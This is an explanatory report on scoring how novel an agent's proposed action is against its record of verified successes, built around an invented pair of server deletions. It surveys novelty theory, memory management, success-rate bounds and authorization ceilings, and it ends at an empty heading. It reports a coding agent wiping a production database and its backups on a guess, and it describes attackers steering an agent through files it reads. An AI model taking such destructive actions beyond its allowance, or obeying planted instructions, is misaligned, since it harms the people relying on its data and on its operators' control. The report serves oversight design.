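# Measuring how novel an action is relative to an agent's demonstrated experience, and why surface similarity misleads

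## What it means for an action to be new to an agent

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by running commands, editing files and sending requests to other software. After some months of work, it has a history of things it did well. Eventually it will propose an action outside that history, and whoever runs it must decide how much the past successes count in favour of the new action. Measuring novelty means putting a number on how far the proposed action is from those successes.

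In this report, an *action* is what an agent proposes to do, together with the situation in which it would do it. The *record* is the store of actions the agent has already carried out, each with its checked outcome. *Novelty* is how far an action lies from the successes in the record, under a stated way of describing actions. Whether an action counts as new therefore depends on the action, the record, the way of describing actions, and the threshold distance beyond which an operator chooses to treat an action as new.

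Research on agents in "open worlds", where unforeseen changes occur, has long treated novelty as relative to the agent. According to *NovPhy* (2023), SAIL-ON, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, defined novelty as situations that violate assumptions in an agent's model of the world. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) makes this idea more specific for agents that work by typing commands into a computer. A successful run may depend on being able to write a file to a particular directory. If that directory becomes read-only, the same solution fails, but one that never used the directory still works. After such changes, average success across seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on one set of tasks and from 56.2% to 39.8% on another. These drops overstate the effect of an arbitrary change, because Singh and colleagues kept only changes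 that made the original solution fail. They do show how poorly success on the original task carries over when an assumption no longer holds.

### Two deletions

This report uses an invented example throughout. An operations agent looks after a company's servers and has a record of 500 actions. In 120 of them, it deleted expired backup folders on a test server, which engineers use to try things out and no customer depends on, and 118 of those deletions succeeded. The agent now proposes two more.

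Action A is the same command with one argument changed. The new argument points the command at the production server, which serves real customers. On that server, the folder is linked to live data, so deleting the folder destroys the data.

Action B repeats the earlier test-server deletion, with the same kind of folder and the same result. But the request is worded differently, and the agent uses a short script instead of the usual command.

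A is the new action for this agent, but someone skimming the log would probably pass it and flag B instead. A has *surface similarity* to past successes, which means likeness in wording, tool names, file names, appearance or topic. B has *structural similarity* to them, which means likeness in what an action depends on and what it brings about. Passing A as covered by the record would be *false familiarity*, and flagging B as new would be *false novelty*.

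In the example, A would be much closer to the old deletions without the link to live data, even though its command would be the same. If the 120 deletions were not in the log, B would be new, although nothing about B or the server would have changed. Novelty depends just as much on how actions are described. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer, 2025) starts from the simplest definition, in which an event is novel at a given moment if it is not in the set of known events. If actions were described by their raw command text, that rule would make nearly every deletion new, since each expired folder has a different date in its name.

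Suppose A is more novel to the agent than B, but a score based on wording puts A at 0.1 from its nearest logged success and B at 0.7. A threshold of 0.3 flags B and passes A, a threshold of 0.05 flags both, and a threshold of 0.8 flags neither. No threshold flags A and passes B, because the score ranks them in the wrong order.

Action A resembles a real incident. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, describes how in April 2026 a coding agent destroyed the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, in nine seconds. The agent had been working in a staging environment, a copy of the live system used for testing. When it ran into a credential problem, it deleted a storage volume that also held the backups, guessing that the deletion would affect only staging. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment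 after acting autonomously* adds that the agent's access token was intended for a limited function but carried broad permissions. The claim that the agent guessed comes from its own answer when the founder questioned it afterwards, which is weak evidence of what went on inside the model. The shared volume and the broad token are better established, and neither could have been discovered from a clean log of staging deletions.

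*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) defines novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of any agent's experience. Molineaux and colleagues object that under agent-relative definitions, two agents cannot meet the "same" novelty unless they have identical pasts, which rules out a fair comparison between them. This is a serious objection for someone building a benchmark, but it matters much less to an operator deciding whether a particular agent may delete a particular folder. The operator wants to know how prepared that agent is, and Molineaux and colleagues grant that agent-relative definitions are useful for this.

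### Novelty in the world, in the observation and in the agent

*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) gives the formal account on which several later papers build. In this framework, the world is in some state $w$ at any moment. The agent never has direct access to $w$, but receives an observation $x = P(w)$, where the perceptual operator $P$ represents all the sensing and processing between the world and the agent. For the operations agent, $w$ includes every link on every server, while $x$ may be only the command line and the folder's name and age. The agent then maps $x$ and its current internal state to a new internal state and an action.

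$E$, the "experience tensor", represents the agent's past as the series of world states the agent has been through. It is external to the agent and does not depend on what the agent remembers. A record contains less than $E$ because it holds only what somebody logged. The two also serve different purposes. $E$ does not distinguish success from failure, but a record used to judge support for an action must, because the two failed deletions in the example do not support a third.

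Next come the dissimilarity functions. $D_w$ takes two world states and returns a number, zero or greater, for how much they differ. $D_o$ does the same for what the agent observes of them. A state $w'$ is a *world novelty* if

$$\min_{w \in E} D_w(w, w') > \delta_w$$

This means that even the closest state in the agent's past is further from $w'$ than the threshold $\delta_w$. *Observation novelty* has the same form, with $D_o$ and its own threshold $\delta_o$. *Agent novelty*, which involves no distance, occurs when the agent cannot map the observation to any of its internal states, or maps it to a state reserved for new inputs. If the agent maps the observation to a wrong state without difficulty, there is no agent novelty.

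The dissimilarity functions depend on the task, so two distinct states can have zero dissimilarity if the task treats them as the same. In *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty*, Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues (2021) accept that this makes a universal theory of novelty impossible and that each domain must supply its own definitions.

For the two deletions, let $D_w$ compare what a deletion removes and $D_o$ compare the text the agent sees. A is then a world novelty, because no earlier deletion removed live data, but it is not an observation novelty, because its text is so close to the old commands. Boult and colleagues call this combination *imperceptible novelty*, and if the agent also fails to register anything new, the novelty is *ignored* as well. B is a *faux novelty*, because its text is far from anything in the log but the world state is an old one for the purposes of the task.

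These labels can change. If the agent's tools listed every link before a deletion, the link would become part of $x$, and a suitable $D_o$ could detect it.

### Regret and nuisance novelty

A large distance may still make no difference to the task. To separate the differences that matter, Boult and colleagues add *regret*, the loss from the action taken minus the loss from the best action available:

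$$R(x, a) = \ell(x, a) - \ell(x, a^*)$$

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues measured dissimilarity between versions of CartPole, a standard test problem in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Straight-line distance between two versions would depend on the choice of units, so they started both versions from the same observed state, applied the same push, and compared the states that followed. They then changed the physics for an agent that was near-optimal in the normal version. When they changed the strength of the pushes, the agent's predictions became wrong, and the error grew with the size of the change. Yet over a wide range the agent kept the pole up as well as before, which surprised them. A constant sideways force on the cart also made the predictions wrong, but performance fell as the force grew. Both changes count as dissimilar, but only the sideways force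 requires a different action. *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, the conference version of the work, classes the change in pushing strength as *managed* novelty, meaning novelty with minimal regret.

World regret can be computed only by an oracle with access to the ground truth, while observation regret is measured against the best agent that works from the observations alone. Boult and colleagues reserve the name *nuisance novelty* for cases where the two significantly disagree, in either direction. For A, world regret is huge because the live data is gone, but observation regret is small because the best agent with only a command line, a folder name and an age to go on would plausibly have deleted the folder too, though a warier one might have taken the server's name as a warning. Under the original definition, A is therefore a nuisance novelty, even though it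 is the dangerous action. For B, both regrets are small, and B is a nuisance novelty only if the unfamiliar script makes a harmless deletion look harmful.

Later authors use "nuisance novelty" in something closer to its everyday sense. In *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World*, Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues (2022) use it to mean novelty that is irrelevant to the task. Their example is a system that labels activities in video and is shown a dancer in a shirt of a colour it has never seen, where the activity is still dancing. *NovelGym* (2024), a test environment for agents, is stricter and counts a change as a nuisance only if it affects neither the agent's task nor its representation of the world. The shirt might not count under this definition, since it could well alter the system's representation. From here on, nuisance novelty means a real difference that has no bearing on whether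 the action succeeds. B has a lot of nuisance novelty, but the changed argument in A is not an example of it.

An evaluator also has to assign regret after the fact because, as Boult and colleagues concede, nobody can know the risk of an unknown state until it becomes known. An operator can use regret to grade a novelty measure on past cases, but not to decide beforehand whether the agent should go ahead with A.

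Novelty is different from uncertainty and risk, though the three are easy to confuse. *Uncertainty* is how unsure a model is about an answer or an outcome, whether or not the case is new. The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) lists ambiguous instructions as one source of uncertainty, and such an instruction can leave an agent as unsure on its hundredth deletion as on its first. *Risk* is how likely an action is to fail, weighted by how much harm the failure would do, so a familiar action can be riskier than a new one.

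### Embeddings, out-of-distribution cases and AUROC

Software has to turn two texts into numbers before it can compute a distance between them. An *embedding* is a list of numbers, often many hundreds of them, that a model computes for a text, an image or an action. Training places the embeddings of items the model treats as alike close together, so the distance between two embeddings measures how unlike the items are. If a model embeds the 118 successful commands along with A, A will probably lie among them, since almost all of its text is the same. The script in B will probably lie further away.

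*Out-of-distribution* describes a case drawn from a different source than a model's training data, such as a night-time photograph given to a classifier trained on daytime ones. Novelty, as used here, is relative to one agent's record rather than to the model's training data. The training data may include thousands of accounts of production deletions even though the agent built on the model has never performed one. These terms are used loosely. For example, in their work on activity recognition, Prijatelj and colleagues use "novelty detection" for out-of-distribution detection, anomaly detection and open set recognition, because all three involve finding samples that the prior data did not represent.

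Researchers often evaluate a novelty score by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the score ranks a random new case above a random familiar one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Two new cases and five familiar ones make ten pairs, so a score that ranks the new case higher in eight of them has an AUROC of 0.8. If A is the only new case and B the only familiar one, the wording score above has an AUROC of 0. A score that fails on cases like A can still have a high AUROC if the test set contains none of them.

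### What the score is for

A novelty score helps an operator decide how much supervision an action gets. If the score is low, the agent might act alone. If it is moderate, the agent might first have to make a fresh backup or do a dry run that lists everything a deletion would remove. If it is high, the agent would stop and ask a person. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, describes three common ways to involve a person: the agent waits for approval before each consequential action, it acts and a person reviews the result before the work continues, or it runs by itself until a risk signal halts it. The review's examples of such signals are sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence, and novelty could be added to them.

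Existing rules for when an agent needs a person's approval can leave out novelty. The rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sends an action to a person if its chance of success falls below a threshold, if it is irreversible, or if it costs more than the agent may spend alone. (The accompanying text also mentions tasks outside a defined scope, but the formula has no term for them.) Suppose the operator estimates the chance of success from the log. The old command succeeded 118 times in 120, or 98.3%, so A passes a 95% threshold, and it costs next to nothing. The rule still sends A to a person because A is irreversible, but it does the same for B and every routine deletion on the test server. An operator who has approved a hundred of those will be tempted to exempt the command, and the rule would then let A run without approval.

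Asking a person for approval doesn't solve the problem by itself either. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists as open questions how an agent can reliably know when to seek approval and how to keep users from rubber-stamping its requests. A reviewer who sees only the command line for A has the same observations as the agent and may well approve it. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a reviewer needs, among other things, the intended change of state and the evidence that connects the action to its objective. It suggests a test in which reviewers predict which resources an action will affect before they see the answer. For now, it advises most teams to keep most consequential actions below full autonomy, because the supporting evidence is thin and specific to each kind of action. The 118 successes are evidence about deleting expired folders on one test server,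 and how far that evidence applies beyond this case depends partly on what the log recorded about each success.

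## The record: what counts as demonstrated experience

An agent's log usually lists the commands it ran and whether each one exited without an error, which is not enough to serve as a record of successes. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a system that turns an agent's verified runs into reusable instructions, called *skills*. For each run, the system records the verdict, the evaluator and its version, the environment, and a pointer to the evidence. If an evaluator turns out to have a bug, an engineer can look up every run it marked as a success. For the operations agent, an entry also needs the full path, the server, and the state of the folder before and after, including any links, because the important comparison between A and the old deletions depends on them.

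*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* would also log proposals that never ran. If an operator keeps only executed actions, the log omits proposals that a reviewer rejected or let time out, and the agent looks more reliable than it is. Human corrections belong in the entry for a similar reason. If a reviewer corrects the target environment of every database query before approving it, the approval rate is 100%, but the agent working alone would have hit the wrong environment every time. If engineers had corrected the path in 20 of the 118 successful deletions, only the other 98 would be evidence of how the agent performs by itself.

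What counts as success depends on the kind of action. A restart command can exit cleanly while the service never comes back up, and a team can merge a patch and revert it the next day. Deleting an old backup looks like a success until somebody needs it. When a failure surfaces late, the original entry therefore has to be corrected, so a logged success can become a failure weeks later.

### Who judges success

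In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three agents to measure how much depends on the judge. One agent answers clinicians' questions by writing code that queries electronic health records, one plans a short path for a self-driving car, and one names the type of attack behind suspicious network traffic. For each new task, the agent looks up the most similar past tasks in its memory and uses those tasks and what it did on them as worked examples. Most of the experiments ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

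In the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, each agent began with 100 or 180 examples and then followed one of four rules for adding its own runs: add nothing, add everything, add what a language model approved, or add only runs that matched the known correct answer closely enough. The last rule stood in for a careful human judge. The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right.

| Rule for adding memories | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
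|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Add everything | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Add what the strict judge approves | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

All three agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, though the difference on network attacks was only a quarter of a point. The strict judge gave the best results for all three. The language model did well on health records, but on driving the agent did worse with it than with a fixed memory.

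For the health-records agent, the "language model" judge was the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. The agent answered about 750 of 2,392 tasks correctly (31.35%), but this rule added 1,781 entries to its memory, so more than half of the runs it declared complete and stored were wrong. A novelty score computed against that memory would often measure the distance to a failed run as if that run had succeeded. Stronger models may well judge their own work better, but an operator would have to check by how much.

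The strict rule is also somewhat unrealistic because it requires an answer key, which a server operator doesn't have. But a script can confirm that the right folder is gone and that every other folder is unchanged, which is a much better check than an exit code.

### How a wrong entry spreads

The choice of judge mattered this much because the agents copied the examples they retrieved. The more closely a new input resembled the retrieved one, the more closely the new output resembled the retrieved output, which Xiong and colleagues call *experience-following*. For the health-records agent, they measured input similarity with question embeddings and output similarity with a tool for detecting plagiarised code. Their main plots show running averages over the whole task sequence, which can hide a lot of variation between cases, but the same pattern appeared when the driving agent used two larger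 models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

Copying an old output helps if it was right, but if it was wrong, the agent repeats the error, and later tasks can copy it again if the new run is also stored in memory. To isolate this *error propagation*, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved examples but replaced the path the agent had produced with the correct one. Performance improved at once under every rule. The corrected version's lead grew over the run when everything was stored or when the language model was the judge. With the strict judge, the lead shrank, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the ordinary version had overtaken the corrected one.

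Some stored runs were poor examples for a different reason. Their inputs looked like the new task, but their outputs did not fit it, so the agent had to rely on its own reasoning. Xiong and colleagues call this *misaligned experience replay*.

Deletion A is worse than both. The logged deletions are correct, and an agent with this habit will probably retrieve and copy them on the production server. A stricter judge would not help, because all 118 entries belong in the record.

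Many agents also store lessons, which are rules or skills that a model infers from past runs. From its 118 successes, the operations agent might infer that expired backup folders are safe to delete, a rule that leaves out both the server and the links. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (October 2026), Wang, Panaganti and Zhou argue that such a rule may return after it is deleted, because the runs it guided are still in memory and the agent may infer it again the next time it draws lessons from them. They call this *error reproduction*.

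Their remedy is to keep the runs and outcomes, write fresh guidance for a task when it seems useful, and then discard the guidance. They tested this with three models in three simulated environments (household chores, web shopping and school science). Agents using this method succeeded on 59.9% of unseen tasks, compared with 53.5% for agents that stored only runs, 49.0% for agents that stored only lessons and 49.3% for agents that stored both. In a direct comparison, discarding the guidance worked better than keeping it in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28 percentage points.

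This is fairly good evidence that stored lessons can do harm, but the evidence for the loop itself is much weaker. Wang and colleagues called a lesson suspect if tasks went worse when the agent retrieved it. They traced lessons back to the earlier lessons that had been in the agent's context, and in most of six settings, the descendants of suspect lessons were more often suspect themselves. But a lesson could also be marked suspect because it tended to come up on hard tasks. They also gave one agent deliberately wrong skills on 30 tasks. It succeeded on 20% of them, compared with 40% with correct skills and 23% with none, so it completed only about one task fewer with wrong skills than with no skills.

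Comparing a new action with the logged runs is a safer way to measure novelty than comparing it with rules inferred from those runs. For example, the log of a deletion contains the server's name, which the inferred rule leaves out.

### Failures and expiry

A record used to judge an agent needs to include its failures, even though the agent may learn better from a memory that omits them. Under the strict rule above, the operations agent would keep 118 successful deletions and discard two failed ones, so anyone who computed a failure rate from the remaining record would get zero. It is also useful to measure a new action's distance from the two failures, since an action close to either one deserves suspicion.

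Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, that outdated knowledge often fails silently because it can still look highly relevant to the task at hand. If someone reorganised the test server in March, a deletion recorded in February is as close in wording to today's proposal as one recorded yesterday, even though the server has since changed.

Xiong and colleagues tested two rules for removing entries. The first removes entries the agent has rarely retrieved recently, and the second removes entries it has retrieved several times with poor results on average. With the strict judge, the second rule raised the health-records agent's score from 38.89% to 42.65% and the network agent's from 63.33% to 67.67%. With a language model as judge, the same rule lowered the network agent's score from 60.67% to 53.08%, which they attribute to the judge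 sometimes discarding good examples. With both rules and the strict judge, the health-records agent scored 42.88% and kept 248 entries instead of 1,012.

An operator should be more reluctant to delete entries, because one that nobody has retrieved for a year may be the only evidence about a rare case, such as a deletion during a disk failure. *Learning by Doing* drops retired skills from search results but keeps earlier versions readable. Expired entries could similarly stop counting towards any score but remain available to investigators.

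### Why training data does not count

An agent built on a large language model has a second kind of past, which is everything the model learned in training. Luo and colleagues treat memory as a store outside the model, whose own knowledge stays fixed in its parameters. The record of demonstrated experience should also be kept outside the model.

Training data should not count as demonstrated experience, partly because an operator cannot compute the distance from a proposed action to the nearest training example. The data is vastly larger than any agent's record, and the companies behind the leading models disclose little about what it contains. Even a complete list of the data would be a poor record, because it would mix tutorials, abandoned code, fiction and accounts of deletions that ended in disaster, mostly without a checked outcome. The people who took those actions also had different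 permissions on different servers.

Training also makes an agent capable, so it might handle its first production deletion perfectly. An operator who relies only on the record of checked outcomes will sometimes call an action new even though the agent would have had no difficulty with it.

### How much a run of successes proves

Suppose an agent has succeeded $n$ times at some kind of action and has never failed. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a run is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

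$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the *rule of three*, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 118 successes without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 2.5%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. For small $n$, the approximation slightly overestimates the bound. With ten clean runs it gives 30%, while the exact formula gives 26%.

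The operations agent did fail, twice in 120 deletions. The exact binomial bound is then the value of $p$ at which two or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{120}{k} p^k (1-p)^{120-k} = 0.05$$

The solution is $p \approx 0.052$. The failure rate in the log is 1.7%, but the log is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 5% of deletions.

*Learning by Doing* applies the same caution by defining a skill's trust value as the lower end of the 95% Wilson score interval, an approximate range for the true success rate. For 118 successes in 120 attempts, the trust value is 94.1%, so the old command fails a 95% threshold that its raw success rate passes. *From Memory to Skills* (2026) uses a smoothed success rate instead. A common kind of smoothing adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 97.5% here and 67% for a skill that has worked once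 in one attempt. Smoothing stops a single success from counting as a 100% success rate, but it still gives a best guess rather than a lower bound.

How low the bound needs to be depends on how much harm a failure would do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that the team decide, before it counts anything, what difference in failures would change its decision. For rare and severe failures, the deployment may never supply enough trials, and then even a perfect record cannot justify letting the agent take the action autonomously. If one lost production database in a thousand deletions is too many, the operator would need about 3,000 production deletions without such a loss, and probably no company has that many.

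All of this assumes that the trials are independent and that the next action comes from the same source as the old ones. If the agent made all 120 deletions overnight in one loop over near-identical folders, they are closer to one trial than to 120. *Learning by Doing* partly accounts for this by distinguishing skills supported by one family of attempts from those supported by at least two. Every past deletion took place on the test server, so Deletion A comes from a different source and the 5% bound does not cover it. Weighting each success by its similarity to the new action can reduce this problem, but only if the similarity score is good.

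A different calculation estimates how often the agent will meet something new. Sort the 500 logged actions into kinds, and suppose that 15 kinds appear exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next action belongs to an unseen kind is

$$\frac{\text{kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{actions seen}} = \frac{15}{500} = 3\%$$

We can see why by removing each of the 500 actions from the log in turn and checking whether its kind appears among the other 499. It is missing only for the 15 actions whose kind occurs only once, so 3% of the logged actions were new relative to the rest. The next action is compared with 500 actions instead of 499, so its chance of being new is also about 3%. At a hundred actions a day, the operator should expect about three actions of unseen kinds.

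The estimate holds only while the work stays the same, so it is no use when the agent first gets access to production. It also depends heavily on how the operator defines a kind of action. If each distinct command is its own kind, the 120 dated folders count as 120 one-offs, and the estimate rises to at least 24%. If "deletes a folder" is a kind, A belongs to a very familiar kind.

### One record, one configuration

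These bounds assume that the agent stays the same. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats a track record as a description of one model version, one set of prompts and one harness, which is the software around the model that runs its tools. If any of these changes, what the record had established is in question again. For example, if the operator swaps in a new model after the 500th action, a different system performed the 118 successful deletions in the record.

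Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, draws a useful distinction here. A piece of evidence $e$ counts at time $t$ only if

$$\text{Valid}(e, t) \wedge \text{Applicable}(e, X_t)$$

where $X_t$ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. The old log entries remain valid after the swap, because the deletions happened and the verdicts were right. Whether they are still applicable is another matter. The surroundings alone can make evidence inapplicable: a trading agent that passed its tests under normal market conditions loses the benefit of those tests in a crash, although nothing about the agent has changed. Shajari tested the scheme on scripted trading scenarios with a simulated broker, which shows that the software enforces the rules but not that the rules prevent harm.

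Discarding the record after every change would be excessive. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) points out that tying an approval to an exact fingerprint of the agent's state catches every change but rejects many harmless ones. Tying it to the list of tools misses changes to the prompt, the memory or the stage of the work. An agent that goes from testing code to publishing it may have the same model, tools and memory, but a mistake now has very different consequences. The paper proposes that an approval should list in advance the kinds of change it survives, and that any other change should suspend it. For the operations agent, that list could include a corrected typo in the prompt, but probably should not include a new model.

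### Autonomy earned skill by skill

Several proposals from 2026 use the record to decide when to give an agent more freedom. In *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a new skill may start under full supervision and gain autonomy as it accumulates runs without incident. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) assigns trust to each skill rather than to the agent as a whole, so a sales agent might qualify leads on its own but only draft contract negotiations for someone else to carry out. Only a human can raise a skill's trust level, and a fixed program can lower it after a severe regression. The paper acknowledges that it leaves open how outcomes should otherwise change the level.

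Keeping skills separate stops success at one from counting towards another, but only if the boundaries between them are in the right places. If "delete an expired backup" is one skill wherever the backup is, all the trust the agent earned on the test server carries over to A.

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) give the most explicit promotion rule. They divide a skill's outputs into equal-sized windows and count how many in each window needed a human correction. A skill moves up a level only if its correction rate is below a limit and lower than it was three windows earlier, enough outputs pass a quality score where one is available, and a human authorises the step. Read literally, this means a skill that has never needed a correction can never move up, because its correction rate cannot fall below zero. They also raise a more serious worry, that a low correction rate may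 only mean the reviewer has stopped looking, and recommend periodic seeded checks of the reviewers. Their pilot, which used 40 to 60 prompts per condition and a language model as grader, did not test the promotion rule.

The proposals handle version changes differently. *Soei* (2026) grants autonomy for a class of tasks once the agent scores well enough on a reference test suite, and withdraws it automatically if rerun tests or production data show that a measure has passed its limit. Its example is a model upgrade that makes a score worse. Weber and Taneja would reject a model update that lowers quality scores, but their promotion formula has no term for the version, so if an update passes, each skill keeps the level it earned under the old model. *Learning by Doing* gives each changed skill a new permanent version and ties outcomes to that version. This covers new instructions but not,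 by itself, a new model following the old ones. Shajari sets the strictest rule. When a change bears on what the agent may do, the agent's earlier authority carries over only if the evidence supports it again.

Rerunning old tasks in a sandbox seems the most workable of these options. The operator could have the new version repeat the 120 logged deletions on a copy of the test server and count only the reruns toward its record. Even if all 120 succeeded, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 2.5% by the rule of three, and the reruns would cover only situations the old version had encountered.

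### Evidence that the agent produces itself

Zhang and Zhang accept that good performance can earn an agent more freedom below a limit, but not that it can raise the limit. Test results, error rates and work histories often come from the same session that stands to gain from them. An attacker who controls a file or web page that the agent reads may also be able to steer the agent and alter its memory. In their model, the user fixes a ceiling $B$, a set of permitted effects, at the start. Whatever permissions the system proposes at time $t$, the agent gets only the part inside the ceiling:

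$$P_t = P_t^{\text{prop}} \cap B$$

A good record may widen $P_t$ within the ceiling $B$. But if the agent can produce that record itself, the only guarantee against an attacker is $B$. A tighter guarantee needs something the agent cannot produce in the session, such as an independent evaluation or a fresh human signature. Zhang and Zhang prove that effects stay within the ceiling, assuming, among other things, that a monitor beyond the agent's control checks every protected effect. They have not measured how often the problem occurs in practice.

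The objection is sound, but the record is still useful for judging reliability. The 118 successes are good evidence that the agent deletes expired test folders competently when nobody interferes, but they give no evidence of what it would do if a file on the server contained instructions to delete something else. Using an outside judge does not fix this, because the judge would have marked the same 118 deletions as correct.

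*Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) argues that a robot's success on authorised tasks cannot show whether it will respect a permission that has since changed. Checking this requires matched tests in which the authority differs. For example, the operator could give the operations agent the same deletion task on a dummy server, once with permission and once without, and see whether it stops when it lacks permission. Until the agent has passed such tests, the operator has good reason to leave the production server out of $B$. If the server is left out, A cannot run, even if a score places it close to past successes.

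## Describing an action so that it can be compared

Someone must decide what to record about each action before software can compare two of them. For a deletion, they could log the text of the command, the tool the agent called and the arguments it passed, the deletion's effect on the system, or the goal it serves. The table shows how A and B compare with the old test-server deletions under each description.

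| Description | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Command text | Looks familiar: one argument differs | Looks new: a script replaces the usual command |
| Tool and arguments | Looks new: no earlier deletion names the production server | Looks new: no earlier deletion used a script |
| Effect on the system | Looks new: live data is destroyed | Looks familiar: an expired test folder disappears |
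| Goal served | Looks familiar: frees disk space | Looks familiar: frees disk space |

The four descriptions produce all four possible pairs of verdicts, and only the description of the effect on the system gives the right pair. That description is also the hardest to obtain, because the command text exists before the agent acts, but somebody has to discover the link to live data before the log can include what A would destroy.

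When an action is described by its tool and arguments, the verdict on whether it is novel also depends on which arguments the operator compares. A workable version would compare the server and ignore the date in the folder's name. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) gives a good reason to keep arguments in the description. It identifies wrong arguments, such as the wrong recipient for an email or the wrong account for a transfer, as the most common way an agent can carry out a reasonable plan badly.

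In some settings, a program can compare the effects of actions. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (2025) tests language models that plan physical tasks. It uses a formal planning language in which each action has a list of what must be true beforehand and a list of what becomes true afterwards. A program extracts both lists and scores how closely an action written by a model matches the correct one. Server tools rarely come with such lists, so an operator would have to write them.

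The choice of description can also reverse a similarity ranking. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) compared how models from the Kimi, GPT and Claude families use tools. On tasks that both models in a pair got wrong, a score based on the order of tool calls rated Kimi and Claude the most similar pair (0.829) and Kimi and GPT the least similar (0.583). With a score based on graph edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one graph into another, Kimi and GPT were slightly more similar (0.594) than Kimi and Claude (0.558).

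Lehman and Stanley's *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) sets out novelty search, which evolves programs, such as robot controllers, by favouring those that behave unlike anything tried so far, without scoring progress towards a goal. This method also depends on how the experimenter chooses to describe behaviour. If robots in a maze are described by where they end up, two that reach the same corner by different routes count as the same. If they are described by their whole route, the two count as different, and the search may spend much of its time finding new ways into one dead end.

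### Alike in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that any two things are alike in some respect, so calling them alike is uninformative until we name the respect. He applied this to actions with the example of someone told to repeat what they just did, who may reasonably ask whether to swat another fly or make the same dance movement again. Whether two acts count as the same behaviour depends on the purpose of the comparison.

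In another of his examples, three glasses stand on a table. Two hold colourless liquids that look alike, but one is water and the other is hydrochloric acid. The third holds water coloured bright red with vegetable dye. A thirsty person should group the red glass with the water. Deletion A is like the acid, and deletion B is like the dyed water.

Goodman also argued that once we name the respect in which things are similar, the word "similar" becomes superfluous. "A is similar to the old deletions in using the same command" means only that they all use the same command. A reviewer would therefore learn more from a novelty alert that listed what A shares with the old deletions, and where it differs, than from one that gave only a distance of 0.1.

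Naming the respects in which actions are similar doesn't tell us which of them will matter next time. Goodman illustrated this with points on a graph. Many curves pass through any set of measured points, so wherever the next point falls, it will lie on one of them. The 118 successful deletions fit both the rule "deleting expired backup folders is safe" and the rule "deleting expired backup folders on the test server is safe", but only the first rule implies that A is safe. Another thousand successes on the test server would not help us choose between the rules, because they would fit both.

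### The ugly duckling theorem

Counting the properties that two things share is a useless way to measure how alike they are if every property counts equally. Satosi Watanabe proved this in 1969, in a result known as the *ugly duckling theorem*.

Treat a property as the class of things that have it. Let O be one of the old deletions, and suppose that O, A and B are the only actions there are. They form seven non-empty classes:

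$$\{O\},\ \{A\},\ \{B\},\ \{O,A\},\ \{O,B\},\ \{A,B\},\ \{O,A,B\}$$

Every pair appears together in exactly two of these classes, so every pair shares exactly two properties. O and A, for example, appear together in $\{O,A\}$ and $\{O,A,B\}$. None of the two-member classes is contrived: O and A use the usual command, O and B remove only expired test data, and A and B have not happened yet.

Any two of $n$ things share $2^{n-2}$ of the $2^n - 1$ non-empty classes, because each of the other $n-2$ things can be in or out of a class that contains both. By this count, a duckling is as similar to a swan as one swan is to another.

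If we compare actions using a short list of features, the result depends on which features we choose. Suppose the list has two features, "uses the usual command" and "runs on the test server". O has both, A has only the first and B has only the second, so A and B are equally close to O. Adding "leaves live data intact" makes B closer, while adding "uses the usual wording in the request" makes A closer. The only way to avoid choosing is to list every yes-or-no feature that can be built from the original two. There are 16 of these, and any two of our three actions agree on exactly eight.

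The usual reply is to weight properties by how much they matter for a practical purpose. The theorem assumes that every property counts equally, but a server operator cares far more about whether live data survives than about how the agent spelled the command. If the survival of live data gets enough weight, B is close to O and A is far from it.

Goodman had considered weighting features by importance, but thought the weights too changeable to support fixed judgements of likeness. A pilot comparing suitcases at an airport cares how heavy they are, while their owner cares where they are going. This is a problem for anyone who wants a single measure of similarity for all purposes. An operator only needs to judge whether an action will succeed without doing harm, so weighting works well enough here. But the operator must choose the weights in advance, and a weight on live data has no effect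 if the description of the action leaves out links.

### Bisimulation metrics

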